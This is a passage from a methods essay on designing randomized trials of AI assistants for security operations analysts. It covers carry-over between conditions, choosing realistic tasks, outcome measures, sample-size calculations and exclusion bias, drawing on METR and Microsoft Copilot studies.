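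Willison came to favour another of the paper's explanations, that the developers already knew their projects very well. Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they knew best. A SOC's senior analysts have similar expertise. A trial shouldn't try to remove this advantage, because they would also have it on the job.

### What METR has found since

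In METR's late-2025 follow-up, AI cut the time per task by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new recruits, though both estimates are imprecise and probably too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates an overall speedup of 6%. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most had a speedup of 25%.

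The returning developers may have learned to use AI, but the comparison can't separate the effect of that learning from other changes. The models had also improved, and METR had changed the pay and lost some of the keenest AI users.

METR has since tried cheaper methods, including a survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the gain in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. People with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains in value. This is consistent with practice increasing the benefit, but people who benefit from AI are also more likely to keep using it. METR doubts the size of the reported gains, partly because developers in its first trial overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points.

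METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13. METR treats these as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gains are substantially lower.

In the most recent study, METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and asked everyone to make a fine-tuning script run faster. With Fable 5, participants needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which avoids much of the imbalance in how practiced participants are at working under each condition. But the 1.8 is the speedup from upgrading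 to a newer model, so it doesn't supersede the 19% slowdown, which came from comparing work with AI to work without it.

None of these studies followed the same people for long enough to trace a learning curve. An experiment with patent lawyers comes closer. Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* reports that the economist David Autor and six Google researchers studied 133 lawyers at 11 firms in 2026, some of whom had an AI drafting assistant. Access to the assistant raised the quality of drafts by 0.34 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. Most of the gain had therefore arrived by day 10, but only 91 of the lawyers completed the full protocol, and a purpose-built assistant may be easier to learn than a general one.

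Among defenders, Bono and colleagues found a 43% time saving for identity administrators. They didn't measure long-term learning or overreliance, so the saving could also grow or shrink over months of use.

### Why working both ways causes carry-over

In METR's first trial, each developer worked on some tasks with AI and some without. The weakness of this design is carry-over, where working under one condition changes how people perform under the other.

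Suppose that analysts are already practised with the assistant, so they take 24 minutes with it and 30 without. Half use it first and half use it second. Those who start with the assistant pick up some good log queries, which they remember when they go back to their usual tools, and this saves them 3 minutes a case:

| Order | First half | Second half | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, then usual tools | 24 minutes | 27 minutes | 3 minutes |
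| Usual tools, then assistant | 30 minutes | 24 minutes | 6 minutes |

The average saving is 4.5 minutes, although the true one is 6. Having half the analysts work in each order does remove some other biases. If everyone became 2 minutes faster in the second half simply from getting used to the trial, the two savings would be 1 and 8 minutes, which still average 4.5. But it can't remove an effect that goes in only one direction, from the assistant to later work without it. If that effect takes $c$ minutes off each later case, then

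$$\text{measured saving} = \text{true saving} - \frac{c}{2}$$

Waiting between conditions doesn't help much in these trials, because analysts who have learned a useful query will still know it a week later. In drug trials, researchers can often wait for the first drug to leave the body before they start the second.

The value of $c$ can also be negative. If analysts rely on the assistant instead of working through problems themselves, and their unaided work becomes 3 minutes slower, the measured saving rises to 7.5 minutes. In his reply to Willison, Rush raised a similar possibility for developers whose unaided skills have weakened through long use of AI.

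Experiments have found signs of carry-over in both directions. In the patent experiment, lawyers with at least seven years' experience did better at a later review without AI if they had previously had access to the assistant, while junior lawyers showed no average gain. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with varying access to AI help, then alone again. Those with easy access to help improved their reward rate by 1.32 between the two solo phases, compared with 1.95 for those who had no AI. The evidence for this difference is weak (P < 0.10 in a one-sided test), and logic puzzles differ greatly from incident response. Still, a trial designer can't assume that carry-over is zero or predict its direction.

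Becker and colleagues let developers choose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI. If developers saved the tasks without AI for when they had the most energy, AI would have looked less helpful than it was. Nobody reported doing this, but the researchers couldn't rule it out. A trial team can prevent it by fixing the task order in advance.

The safest design keeps each analyst in one condition for the whole trial. METR notes that this makes it harder to detect an effect with the same number of people. If a trial has so few analysts that everyone must work in both conditions, the researchers should also report the result from the first half alone. In the example, that result is 30 − 24 = 6 minutes, which is free of carry-over but uses only half the data.

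### Training both groups fairly

A trial team can handle practice in five steps:

1. Measure AI skill before assigning anyone to a group.
2. Train both groups for the same length of time, each on its own tools.
3. Require everyone to pass a proficiency check.
4. Record every result with its place in the sequence of cases.
5. Report the effects of first use and practised use separately.

For the first step, a ten-minute exercise is better than just asking people how many hours they have used AI, which isn't reliable enough, as METR's misreported figure shows. Candidates could ask an assistant that isn't part of the trial to write a log query, then find the mistake in it. The team can then randomise skilled and unskilled users separately, so that chance doesn't put most of the quick learners in one group. The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested both this and adjusting for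 AI skill in the analysis.

Both groups should train on the same practice cases, since these teach people about the tasks as well as the tools. If the treatment group needs six hours, the control group should also get six. The control group will probably learn less in that time because it already knows its tools. That is acceptable, since the aim is to get both groups to their normal working speed. None of the practice cases should reappear in the trial.

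Becker and colleagues trained their developers live and checked that they could get Cursor to edit their code, accept its changes and return to an earlier version. An analyst who will use the assistant needs a harder check, which might be to trace one of the assistant's claims back to the log entry behind it and catch a verdict that the researchers have deliberately made wrong. Control participants could show that they can find a device's owner and reconstruct a login history. Anyone who fails should get more practice and another try. Dropping people who fail after they have been assigned to a group would be a mistake, because the two checks differ and would remove different kinds of people from each group.

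Recording the order in which each participant completes the cases takes little effort and lets researchers plot the learning curve instead of guessing its shape. They should give each participant the cases in a different random order, so that an easy case near the end doesn't look like learning. They should also plot the control group's curve. If control analysts get steadily faster, they are still learning the test console, and the early results overstate the assistant's benefit.

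In the invented trial, the team could name the first case and cases 16 to 20 in its protocol as the two periods to report. It would then report that participants with the assistant were 20% slower on first use and 19% faster with practice. To measure first use, the team has to let at least some of the treatment group start without practice cases with the assistant. The team can also report results by participants' earlier experience. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a trial on AI assistants and the maintainability of software, estimates the effect on completion time separately for people who use AI habitually.

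How much training to provide, like the rest of the control condition, depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform. If a SOC plans to give its analysts only a short video, a trial with six hours of coaching will overstate the benefit in the first weeks, and perhaps for longer if some analysts give up on the assistant. A laboratory deciding whether to release a model may care more about how well people will use it after years of practice, which a trial of a few days can't measure. If the gap between the groups is still widening on the last case and the trend continues, the gain measured after practice is only a lower bound on the eventual gain.

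## Choosing tasks that resemble the defenders' work

The control group gets no benefit from a tool that isn't useful for the tasks, even if both groups know their tools well. Log search, for example, doesn't help an analyst whose only task is to explain what a suspicious script does. A trial team can spend months reproducing a SOC's tools and still end up with something close to a stripped control because of the tasks it chose.

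In this invented case, an analyst investigates an alert in three steps, and the assistant helps only with the second:

| Step | Usual tools | Usual tools and assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Find the script among the day's records | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Work out what it does | 10 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Decide whether it matters here and what to do | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Whole case | 30 minutes | 24 minutes |

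A trial that gives analysts the whole case would show a time saving of 20%, but one that only asks them to explain the script would show 60%. The assistant saves six minutes in both trials, but the second leaves out the steps in which analysts rely on log search, asset records and colleagues. The choice of tasks can also hide a gain. An assistant that mainly helps analysts find the right script would look useless if the researchers supplied the script.

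### How closely the Copilot tasks fitted the product

In Microsoft's Copilot trials, each of the four tasks matched something Copilot was built to do. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were "closely linked to Copilot's capabilities" and expect its performance to be less extraordinary in real work, where the fit would be looser. They distinguish between helping an analyst figure something out, such as what a given script does, and "figuring out what needs figuring out". SOC analysts usually have to start by working out what to investigate, because an alert seldom shows which of the many records they need to read.

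They cite the incident report task as some evidence that Copilot helps with this too, because its questions cover the whole incident. Novices with Copilot were 25% more accurate on that task. Professionals with Copilot were faster but no more accurate (3.13 against 3.15 out of 5). Participants answered a set list of questions, so the task doesn't show whether Copilot helps an analyst decide what to ask.

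The time saved at equal accuracy varied a great deal between tasks:

| Task | Professionals | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Incident summary | 46.2% | 28.5% |
| Incident report | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Script analysis | 10.1% | 22.0% |
| Response steps | 26.3% slower | 19.2% |

The professionals' figure for script analysis and the novices' figures for the summary and response steps are not statistically significant at the 5% level. Professionals saved the most time on the summary, which Copilot could write for them to paste in. A SOC whose analysts rarely write summaries should therefore expect a smaller time saving than the professionals' overall 23%.

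Edelman and colleagues suggest that professionals were slower at choosing response steps because Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open and this was by far the shortest task. A 20-second wait adds 2% to a 15-minute task but 17% to a 2-minute task. A single 20-second wait would cause a 26% slowdown only on a task of about 76 seconds. If the task took longer than that, professionals must have waited more than 20 seconds, waited more than once or lost time in some other way.

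Novices used the same slow assistant on the same task and benefited overall, probably because they were also 43% more accurate with it, and the comparison at equal accuracy takes that gain into account. Professionals gained almost no accuracy on this task, so they had little to offset the wait.

Newer assistants may open faster, but analysts still need time to write a prompt and read the answer. Researchers can exaggerate these fixed delays by splitting long investigations into short questions. If they split a 30-minute case into 15 questions and the assistant has to reload for each, the total loading time grows from 20 seconds to 5 minutes. But if analysts normally close an alert every two minutes, short tasks measure the assistant's effect accurately.

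### Microsoft's trial with IT administrators

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, Bono and Xu (2024) looked more closely at how the type of task affects the gain. They recruited freelancers to troubleshoot failed sign-ins, work out the effects of device policies and diagnose faulty devices. The 181 people in the analysis all used Microsoft's consoles for managing accounts and devices, filled with simulated data for a small organisation, and half also had Copilot. Both groups could use web searches and other AI tools, and a quarter of the control participants said they had used AI, mostly ChatGPT. The trial therefore measured what Copilot added for people who could already use a public chatbot.

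Copilot users were 35% more accurate (6.97 against 5.18 points out of 11) and took 30% less time at equal accuracy. Copilot and the chatbots available to the control group have both changed since 2024, so these averages are mainly of historical interest. The results by question type are more useful to a trial designer:

| Question type | Control score | Copilot score | Relative gain | Time with Copilot |
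|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 45% | 50% | 12% (not significant) | 25% longer |
| Select all that apply | 68% | 83% | 22% | 24% shorter |
| Written answer | 22% | 55% | 146% | 61% shorter |

Bono and Xu conclude that Copilot helps more with more complex tasks. The percentage-point gains (5, 15 and 33) rise in the same order, but less sharply than the relative gains, because the control group scored so low on written answers.

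The trial's bonuses may explain some of that low score. They depended on both speed and accuracy, and Bono and Xu note that a rational participant might skip a question that looked too hard to answer in a reasonable time. A written answer takes the most effort, so people would probably skip it first, whereas an administrator who has to get a colleague's laptop working can't skip the problem.

The format of a question can affect the measured uplift more than its subject does. In the device policy tasks, Copilot raised the score by 12% on the multiple-choice questions and by 275% on the written summary (from 0.18 to 0.69 of a point), although both tested similar knowledge. A trial with only the multiple-choice questions would have made Copilot look much less useful than a trial with only the written summary.

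Copilot's loading time probably explains part of the slowdown on multiple-choice questions, since people who knew the answer could click it immediately. Copilot users also spent much longer on the first of these questions than on the other three, which suggests they were still learning. Excluding that question, they were 11% slower, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

### Drawing cases from real records

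The simplest way to get realistic tasks is to draw closed cases at random from the SOC's own records for the past few months, so that each type of case appears about as often as it does on the job. The person who draws them should not have seen how the assistant handles them. If the vendor picks the cases, or the team picks ones that make a good demonstration, the tasks will favor the product's strengths. Senior analysts should then recheck the answers, because the analyst who closed a case may have been wrong.

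Closed cases leave out the attacks that nobody noticed. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied four years of network alerts at a US supercomputing centre, along with reports on the successful attacks it later investigated. Network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 attacks in that period. The study covered only one, unusually open network and lacked alerts from individual machines, but any SOC's alert queue has such gaps. A trial team can fill some of them with cases from incident reports or with staged attacks.

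The wording of a task can also give away part of the answer. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI models built from exercises used to train junior analysts. Many of the original questions were leading. One asked which address was responsible for a port scan (an attempt to find open entry points on a machine), which reveals that there was a scan. The revised version first asks whether there is any evidence of one.

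The change can help or hurt. GPT-4o-mini named the wrong address when asked the leading question but the right one when asked the open version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found a web address that an attacker had visited when the question mentioned the type of file, but gave up when it didn't. These examples show that the wording can decide whether a case is solved, but they are single examples from older models working without people, so they don't show which way leading questions would bias an uplift trial.

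Jajodia and colleagues concede that even the revised questions guide the investigation. Researchers can give less guidance by providing participants with only the alert and their tools, and asking what happened and what the SOC should do. Graders can still use a fixed list of facts, as long as participants don't see it. The same applies to trials with outbreak investigators, who could infer from the question "Which restaurant did the patients visit?" that the patients had all visited the same restaurant.

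### Harmless cases and private context

At the supercomputing centre, only about 0.01% of network alerts were associated with successful attacks. Attacks usually make up a far larger share of test sets. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) mentions a test set in which 40% of the cases were real threats. Jajodia and colleagues included harmless alerts in their test, but 55 of the 135 alerts (41%) were attacks. Both incidents in the Copilot trials were attacks, so those trials couldn't measure false alarms.

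The mix of cases also affects the average time saved. Suppose an assistant saves 10 minutes on an attack and 2 minutes on a harmless alert. If 40% of the trial's cases are attacks, the average saving is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 minutes per case. If only 2% of the cases in the analysts' real queue are attacks, the average saving there is 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 2 ≈ 2.2 minutes. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* warns readers to interpret results from such skewed test data with care.

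The trial should copy the share of attacks among cases that reach the analysts, which may differ from the share among raw alerts. The supercomputing centre, for instance, has blocked some suspicious addresses automatically since 2020. If attacks are too rare even among the cases analysts see, the team can include extra ones and weight the results for each type of case by its real frequency, as in the calculation above. As with DNA orders, weighting can't reproduce the effect of a long run of harmless cases on people's attention, so the team should keep the share of attacks as low as the budget allows.

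The harmless cases also need to be harmless for realistic reasons. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed and interviewed SOC staff, who attributed most false alarms to "benign triggers", which are alerts that fire correctly but have a legitimate explanation within the organisation. For example, an alert might warn about an outdated version of Java that the organisation knowingly keeps because an old system needs it. Yang and colleagues put 49% of the supercomputing centre's alerts in this category, and at least another 27% were failed attacks.

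Analysts need local knowledge to settle such a case, as with the Cloudflare tunnels in the university SOC. A usual-tools control benefits most from its tools in these cases, so omitting the cases favours an assistant that works only from the alert. The team should give both groups the same private context and include cases that depend on it. In a trial of DNA order review, one such case might be an order with an odd delivery address that is explained by the notes on the customer's earlier orders.

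### Escalation and time limits

At the supercomputing centre, 65% of successful attacks took more than one analyst to investigate. A trial that forces each participant to choose between "attack" and "harmless" leaves out passing doubtful cases to someone more senior, which is a normal part of the job. Participants should be able to escalate, and graders should count an escalation as correct when the SOC's procedures call for one. The trial should also count the senior analyst's time, as in the trial of DNA order review.

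Time limits should be based on real shifts. If control analysts need about 30 minutes for a case and analysts with the assistant need about 20, a 25-minute limit will let most of the assistant group finish and stop most of the control group. It will then look from the completion rates as if the assistant makes the work possible, when it only shortens the work by about 10 minutes. A two-hour limit avoids this but also removes the pressure to decide which checks to skip.

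It is better to give each participant a queue too long to finish in a half-day session. Participants then have to decide how long to spend on each alert, as they do at work. The team can also count the alerts that participants did not reach and compare accuracy early and late in the session. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* formally defines both measures, the uninvestigated rate and the decline in decision quality over a shift.

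Some work takes too long to fit into any session. Yang and colleagues found that investigations after an attack lasted 53 days on average. A trial can give participants the findings from the first few days and test the next stage, but the result then applies only to that stage.

### Tasks that everyone or no one solves

A ceiling effect occurs when people score so close to the maximum that the test can't register an improvement. In the following invented case, four analysts search an incident for evidence, and the assistant helps each of them find three more items. The graders' checklist contains only the 10 most obvious items, which everyone finds first:

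| | Items found without assistant | Items found with assistant | Score without assistant | Score with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 8 | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| Analyst B | 10 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| Analyst C | 12 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Analyst D | 14 | 17 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 11 | 14 | 9.5 | 10 |

The real gain is 3 items, but the measured gain is 0.5. The scores also suggest that the assistant helped only the weakest analyst, although it helped all four equally. A checklist of 17 or more items would have shown the full gain.

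This happened in *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of getting people to work better with AI. On one task, 68% of participants scored 20 out of 20, and the training had no significant effect on the average score (P = 0.223). An exploratory analysis that split the scores into two categories suggested a benefit (P = 0.022), but exploratory results are weaker evidence. Part of the problem was the grader, a language model that gave an average score of 17.3, while human graders gave 11.8 and used more of the scale. A stricter grader might have fixed much of the problem without a harder task.

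Professionals gained less accuracy from Copilot than novices did. A ceiling effect can't fully explain this, since professionals without Copilot averaged only 9.07 out of 15, but some questions may still have been too easy for them.

A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that almost everyone fails with or without help. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial came close to this, as only nine of 153 people completed the core tasks.

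A pilot with about ten analysts from outside the trial can identify tasks that are much too easy or much too hard. The team should replace these with others of the same type. A pilot this small can still misjudge a task. If 80% of analysts can solve it, all ten in the pilot will do so about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The team should never choose tasks by how much the assistant helped in the pilot, because that would bias the trial toward the desired result.

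Much of a SOC's real work is easy, so removing every easy task would make the trial less representative. For routine alerts that everyone classifies correctly, the team can keep the task and measure time or the completeness of the report instead of accuracy.

### What to measure

Each of the main outcomes can improve while the SOC's defence gets worse:

| Outcome | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
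|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes of work per case, including escalations | Analysts close alerts without investigating |
| Missed threats | Share of attacks that analysts close as harmless or never open | Analysts escalate everything |
| False alarms | Share of harmless cases that analysts treat as attacks | Analysts close everything |
| Quality of the report | Correct facts, unsupported claims and a usable next step | Long, fluent reports hide a wrong conclusion |

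Time is the easiest outcome to measure and the riskiest to use alone. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that judging analysts by how many tickets they process, or how quickly they close them, encourages them to dismiss alerts as false positives. This is an experienced agency's warning, not an experimental result, but a trial that pays participants for speed creates the same incentive.

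Speed does help defenders if they use the saved time to look at more alerts. For a queue with $A$ attacks,

$$\text{attacks caught} = A \times \text{share of alerts investigated} \times \text{share of attacks recognised}$$

An analyst might face 60 alerts in an eight-hour shift, three of them attacks at random places in the queue. At 12 minutes per alert, the analyst gets through 40. An analyst who recognises 90% of the attacks they look at then catches 3 × 40/60 × 0.9 = 1.8 on average. With an assistant, the analyst spends 8 minutes per alert and gets through all 60. But if they too often accept the assistant's verdict that an alert is harmless, and recognise only half of the attacks, they catch 1.5 on average.

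A trial that measured only time would show a 33% saving, and uninvestigated alerts would fall from 20 to zero, but more attackers would get in. The assistant would improve the SOC's defence only if analysts using it recognised more than 60% of the attacks (1.8/3). A small drop in recognition can therefore be worth accepting when the queue is too long to finish.

The 30% time saving that Bono and colleagues found in live SOCs could reflect better investigations, hastier ones or some of each. They measured the time from when an analyst first opened an incident until someone marked it as resolved, but not whether the analyst had resolved it correctly. The main analysis also excluded incidents that took more than 12 hours, which may include some of the most serious. Raising the limit to two days gave a similar estimate of 32%, though it was less certain (P = 0.064).

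The National Cyber Security Centre prefers to measure how quickly a SOC detects and responds to attacks. Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead* explains that real attacks that get inside an organisation should be too rare for this, so the agency recommends staging them. A red team attacks covertly. A purple team works openly with the defenders and can cover more types of attack in the same time. A trial in a working SOC could stage the same attacks on shifts with and without the assistant. Timing should start when the attack begins, because timing from when an analyst first opens an alert leaves out the hours the alert spent in the queue and misses attacks whose alerts nobody opened.

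## Sample size when the expected gain is small

Whichever outcome a trial measures, the gain is normally smaller against a usual-tools control than against an internet-only control. A smaller gain is harder to distinguish from chance differences between the groups, so a trial with the better, usual-tools control needs more people.

Take again the alert that analysts investigate in 20 minutes with the assistant, and assume that individual times have a standard deviation of 20 minutes in every group:

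| Control group | Gain | Standardised effect size (d) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 30 minutes | 1.5 | 7 |
| Usual tools | 10 minutes | 0.5 | 63 |
| Usual tools and a public chatbot | 4 minutes | 0.2 | 393 |

If a SOC's analysts already use a chatbot, its trial needs a sample 56 times as large as a trial that uses internet access alone as the control.

### Calculating the number of people

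The last column comes from the standard formula for comparing the averages of two equal groups:

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\text{significance}} + z_{\text{power}})^2}{d^2}$$

- $n$ is the number of people in each group, so the whole trial needs twice as many.
- $d$ is the expected gain divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.
- $z_{\text{significance}}$ sets how strong the evidence must be. It is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, because a useless assistant would produce a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors in 5% of trials. At the 0.5% level it is 2.81.
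- $z_{\text{power}}$ sets the chance of a significant result if the gain is real. It is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%.
- The 2 is there because both groups' averages contain random error.

At 5% significance and 80% power, the top of the fraction is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² = 15.7. Dividing by $d^2$ gives the middle column below:

| d | People per group at 5% | People per group at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
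| 0.8 | 25 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 107 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 296 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of people.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes the 0.5% threshold for new claims about AI's effects, partly because early studies set precedents for a young field. Suppose researchers test 1,000 AI features, of which 100 really help. With 80% power, they get significant results for 80 of those 100. At the 5% threshold, about 45 of the 900 useless features also produce significant results, so 36% of the significant results are false. At 0.5%, four or five are false, or about 5% of the significant results.

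The stricter threshold requires about 70% more people. The larger trial is reasonable for a laboratory making a public claim, but a SOC that can cancel its contract after three months may prefer the smaller one. The professionals' gain in accuracy from Copilot (P = 0.04) meets only the looser threshold.

The designer also has to guess $d$ before the trial, and people usually guess too high. Hong and colleagues planned their laboratory trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, in which case about 75 people per group would give 90% power. Outside experts and forecasters predicted lower rates for the two groups, 12% and 27%, but these were still far too high. Only 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group succeeded. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of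 success.

The guidelines suggest planning for a $d$ of 0.3 to 0.4 when there is no good earlier evidence. A pilot can improve the estimates of the standard deviation and the control group's performance, but ten or twenty people are too few to estimate the gain.

### What a trial of 150 people can detect

Most published defender trials have about 150 to 170 participants. That is large for the field, since the median was 110 among the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with experts.

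Two groups of 75 give 80% power for a $d$ of 0.46 or more, or 0.60 at the stricter threshold. The phishing trial divided its participants among three groups, so its main comparison had 52 analysts in one group and 56 in the other, which gave 80% power only for a $d$ of about 0.54 or more. These trials can detect a large gain over a weak control but would often miss a small gain over a good one.

When a small trial does find a significant gain, the estimate is likely to be too high. If the true $d$ is 0.3, results vary with the size of the trial as follows:

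| People per group | Chance of a significant gain | Smallest significant d | Average d of the significant gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18% | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 75 | 45% | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 175 | 80% | 0.21 | 0.34 |

With 75 people per group, the measured $d$ has to reach 0.32 to be significant, so every significant result overstates the true effect of 0.3. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It misleads buyers most when vendors publish only their significant results, because buyers then see only the trials in which chance inflated the gain.

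The Copilot trial with professionals may be an example. Its result was only just significant (P = 0.04), so the true gain could easily be smaller than the one measured. With 147 people in two equal groups, that P value implies a $d$ of about 0.34. The professionals also lacked their usual tools. If those tools would have cut the gain from 0.67 points to 0.37, as in the invented adjustment used earlier, $d$ would fall to about 0.19. Detecting that would take roughly 450 people per group, about six times the trial's size.

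The guidelines cite evidence that repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half the size of the originals. A trial designed to detect half the published gain needs four times as many participants as one designed to detect the full gain.

### Getting more information from each person

Few organisations can recruit 350 analysts, but a good pre-test can halve the number needed. Everyone works through a few cases with their usual tools before being assigned to a group, and the researchers then adjust each person's final score for the earlier one. This removes much of the variation caused by differences in analysts' skill. If the two scores have a correlation of $r$, the required number is multiplied by $1 - r^2$. A correlation of 0.7 gives 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, which cuts 175 people per group to about 90.

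A correlation of 0.3 between pre-test and outcome scores would cut the required sample size only to about 159, so the pre-test should resemble the real work. A ten-minute quiz on security terms probably won't predict how well someone investigates an incident.

Finer outcomes also help detect a small gain. In the laboratory trial, few people finished the core tasks, but Hong and colleagues also tracked how far everyone got. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Their model of this progress put the probability that AI access helped at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. Getting further is not the same as finishing, so a trial shouldn't replace one outcome with the other without saying so. But a designer who expects many failures can choose a graded main outcome in advance, such as the number of key facts found.

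A third option is to give each person several cases. Averaging over $m$ cases reduces the effect of luck on any one of them and changes the required number of people to

$$n_m = n_1 \times \frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two cases handled by the same person. If one case per person would require 175 people per group and $\rho$ is 0.3, the requirement falls as follows:

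| Cases per person | People per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 175 |
| 4 | 83 |
| 10 | 65 |
| Unlimited | 53 |

The first few extra cases per analyst greatly reduce the number of analysts a trial needs, but later ones hardly reduce it, because even a thousand cases from one analyst can't show how much analysts differ. In the phishing trial, 167 analysts judged 25 emails each, for a total of 4,175 decisions. If any two decisions by the same analyst had a correlation of only 0.1, the 4,175 decisions would carry as much information as about 1,230 independent ones. Treating them all as independent would make the confidence interval far too narrow.

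Adding participants also doesn't make up for having few cases. The Copilot trials used two staged incidents, and the Cloud Security Alliance trial used two alerts. Ten thousand participants would have given a very precise estimate of the gain on those cases, but little indication of whether it holds for others.

Having each person work both with and without the assistant reduces the required number of participants the most. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes such an experiment on repairing software vulnerabilities. After two training scenarios, each participant repairs two programs by hand and two with a language model, with 30 minutes allowed for each. The groups' schedules ensure that some participants repair each program by hand and others repair it with the model.

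In the example above, 62 people who each worked two cases both ways would give the same power as 166 people who each worked four cases one way. That assumes the assistant helps everyone equally and nothing carries over from one condition to the other. Carry-over is likely when analysts learn from an assistant, so the design with 104 fewer people may give a biased result.

### Assigning whole teams

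Analysts who sit together share tips, so it may be necessary to give the assistant to whole teams. Teammates also tend to perform alike, because they have the same manager, procedures and alerts. The sixth member of a team therefore adds less information than a stranger would, and the required number of people is multiplied by

$$1 + (\text{team size} - 1) \times \text{correlation within teams}$$

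If a trial randomizes teams of six and teammates' outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5, so each group needs about 263 people, or 44 teams, instead of 175 people. If the correlation is 0.2, each group needs 350 people.

The alternative is to assign individuals and accept some contamination. If a fifth of the control group gets the full benefit of AI, the measured gain shrinks to 80% of the true one. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so it grows by a factor of 1/0.8² = 1.56, to about 273 people per group. The two options therefore need nearly the same number of people in these examples. Team assignment is better because it estimates the whole gain, while adding people to the contaminated trial would not correct its 20% underestimate.

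This advantage disappears when there are few teams. With three teams in each group, one unusually good team can decide the result, and adding analysts to the same teams won't help much. A SOC with only a few teams would do better to assign individuals and separate the groups by shift, or to join other SOCs in running the same protocol. A pre-test can offset much of the increase in sample size that contamination requires, since 175 × 0.51 × 1.56 is about 140.

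### Dropping people after assignment

Some participants click through the questions at random to collect their fee. They add noise, so researchers are tempted to remove the lowest scorers before the analysis. But a participant's score depends partly on whether they had the assistant, so the same cutoff removes different kinds of people from each group. In this invented trial, each group has 100 analysts, and researchers drop everyone who scores below 4, the score expected from guessing:

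| | Control | Assistant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 stronger analysts | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 20 weaker analysts | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Average of everyone | 7.6 | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| Average after dropping low scorers | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0 |

The assistant helped every analyst, but the measured gain disappears because the cutoff removes weaker analysts only from the group without help. The same error can also hide harm, if an assistant misleads a few analysts so badly that they fall below the cutoff and are dropped.

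Microsoft's trials had exclusions of this kind. Edelman and colleagues excluded people who scored below the level of random guessing, but did not report how many came from each group. In the phishing trial, Bono excluded 13 people who scored under 40%: three from the Aware group, six from the Blind group and four from the control group. He writes that this did not affect his qualitative results, which is plausible because the numbers are small and fairly even, but readers can't check how much the estimates changed.

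The 40% rule is also a poor test of effort. If it refers to the share of emails classified correctly, someone who guessed on all 25 would fall below it only about 11% of the time, so most guessers would stay in the trial. An anxious analyst who flagged every email would catch all five attacks in the queue but classify only 20% of the emails correctly, so the rule would exclude them. Analysts can fail at the job by being too cautious, and an assistant might change how often that happens.

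The safer main analysis is intention-to-treat, which keeps everyone in the group they were assigned to. The guidelines recommend this, along with registering any exclusion rules in advance and reporting the results with and without the excluded people. Researchers can screen out careless participants without bias if they do it before assignment, for example by requiring a minimum score on the pre-test.

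An intention-to-treat analysis doesn't solve every problem caused by participants' lack of effort. In the Copilot trial, for example, many novices in the control group seem to have given up. Keeping them in the analysis correctly measures what happened in the trial, but part of the gain in accuracy may come from Copilot keeping people motivated, which would matter less in a real incident.

The estimate of time saved at equal accuracy also depends on comparing slow and fast people within the control group, and random assignment doesn't make those people alike. If the fast, inaccurate ones had given up, the comparison exaggerates how much extra time accuracy takes and therefore how much time Copilot saves. Paying participants for serious attempts would prevent more of this bias than any later adjustment.

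As a secondary analysis, researchers can also estimate the gain for people who use the assistant because they were assigned to it. They divide the intention-to-treat gain by the difference between the groups in the share of people who used the assistant. If 80% of the assistant group and 10% of the control group used it, and the overall saving was 4.2 minutes, the saving for those people is 4.2 / 0.7 = 6 minutes. This works only if assignment has no effect on people whose use it doesn't change.

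### Reporting that a trial found no gain

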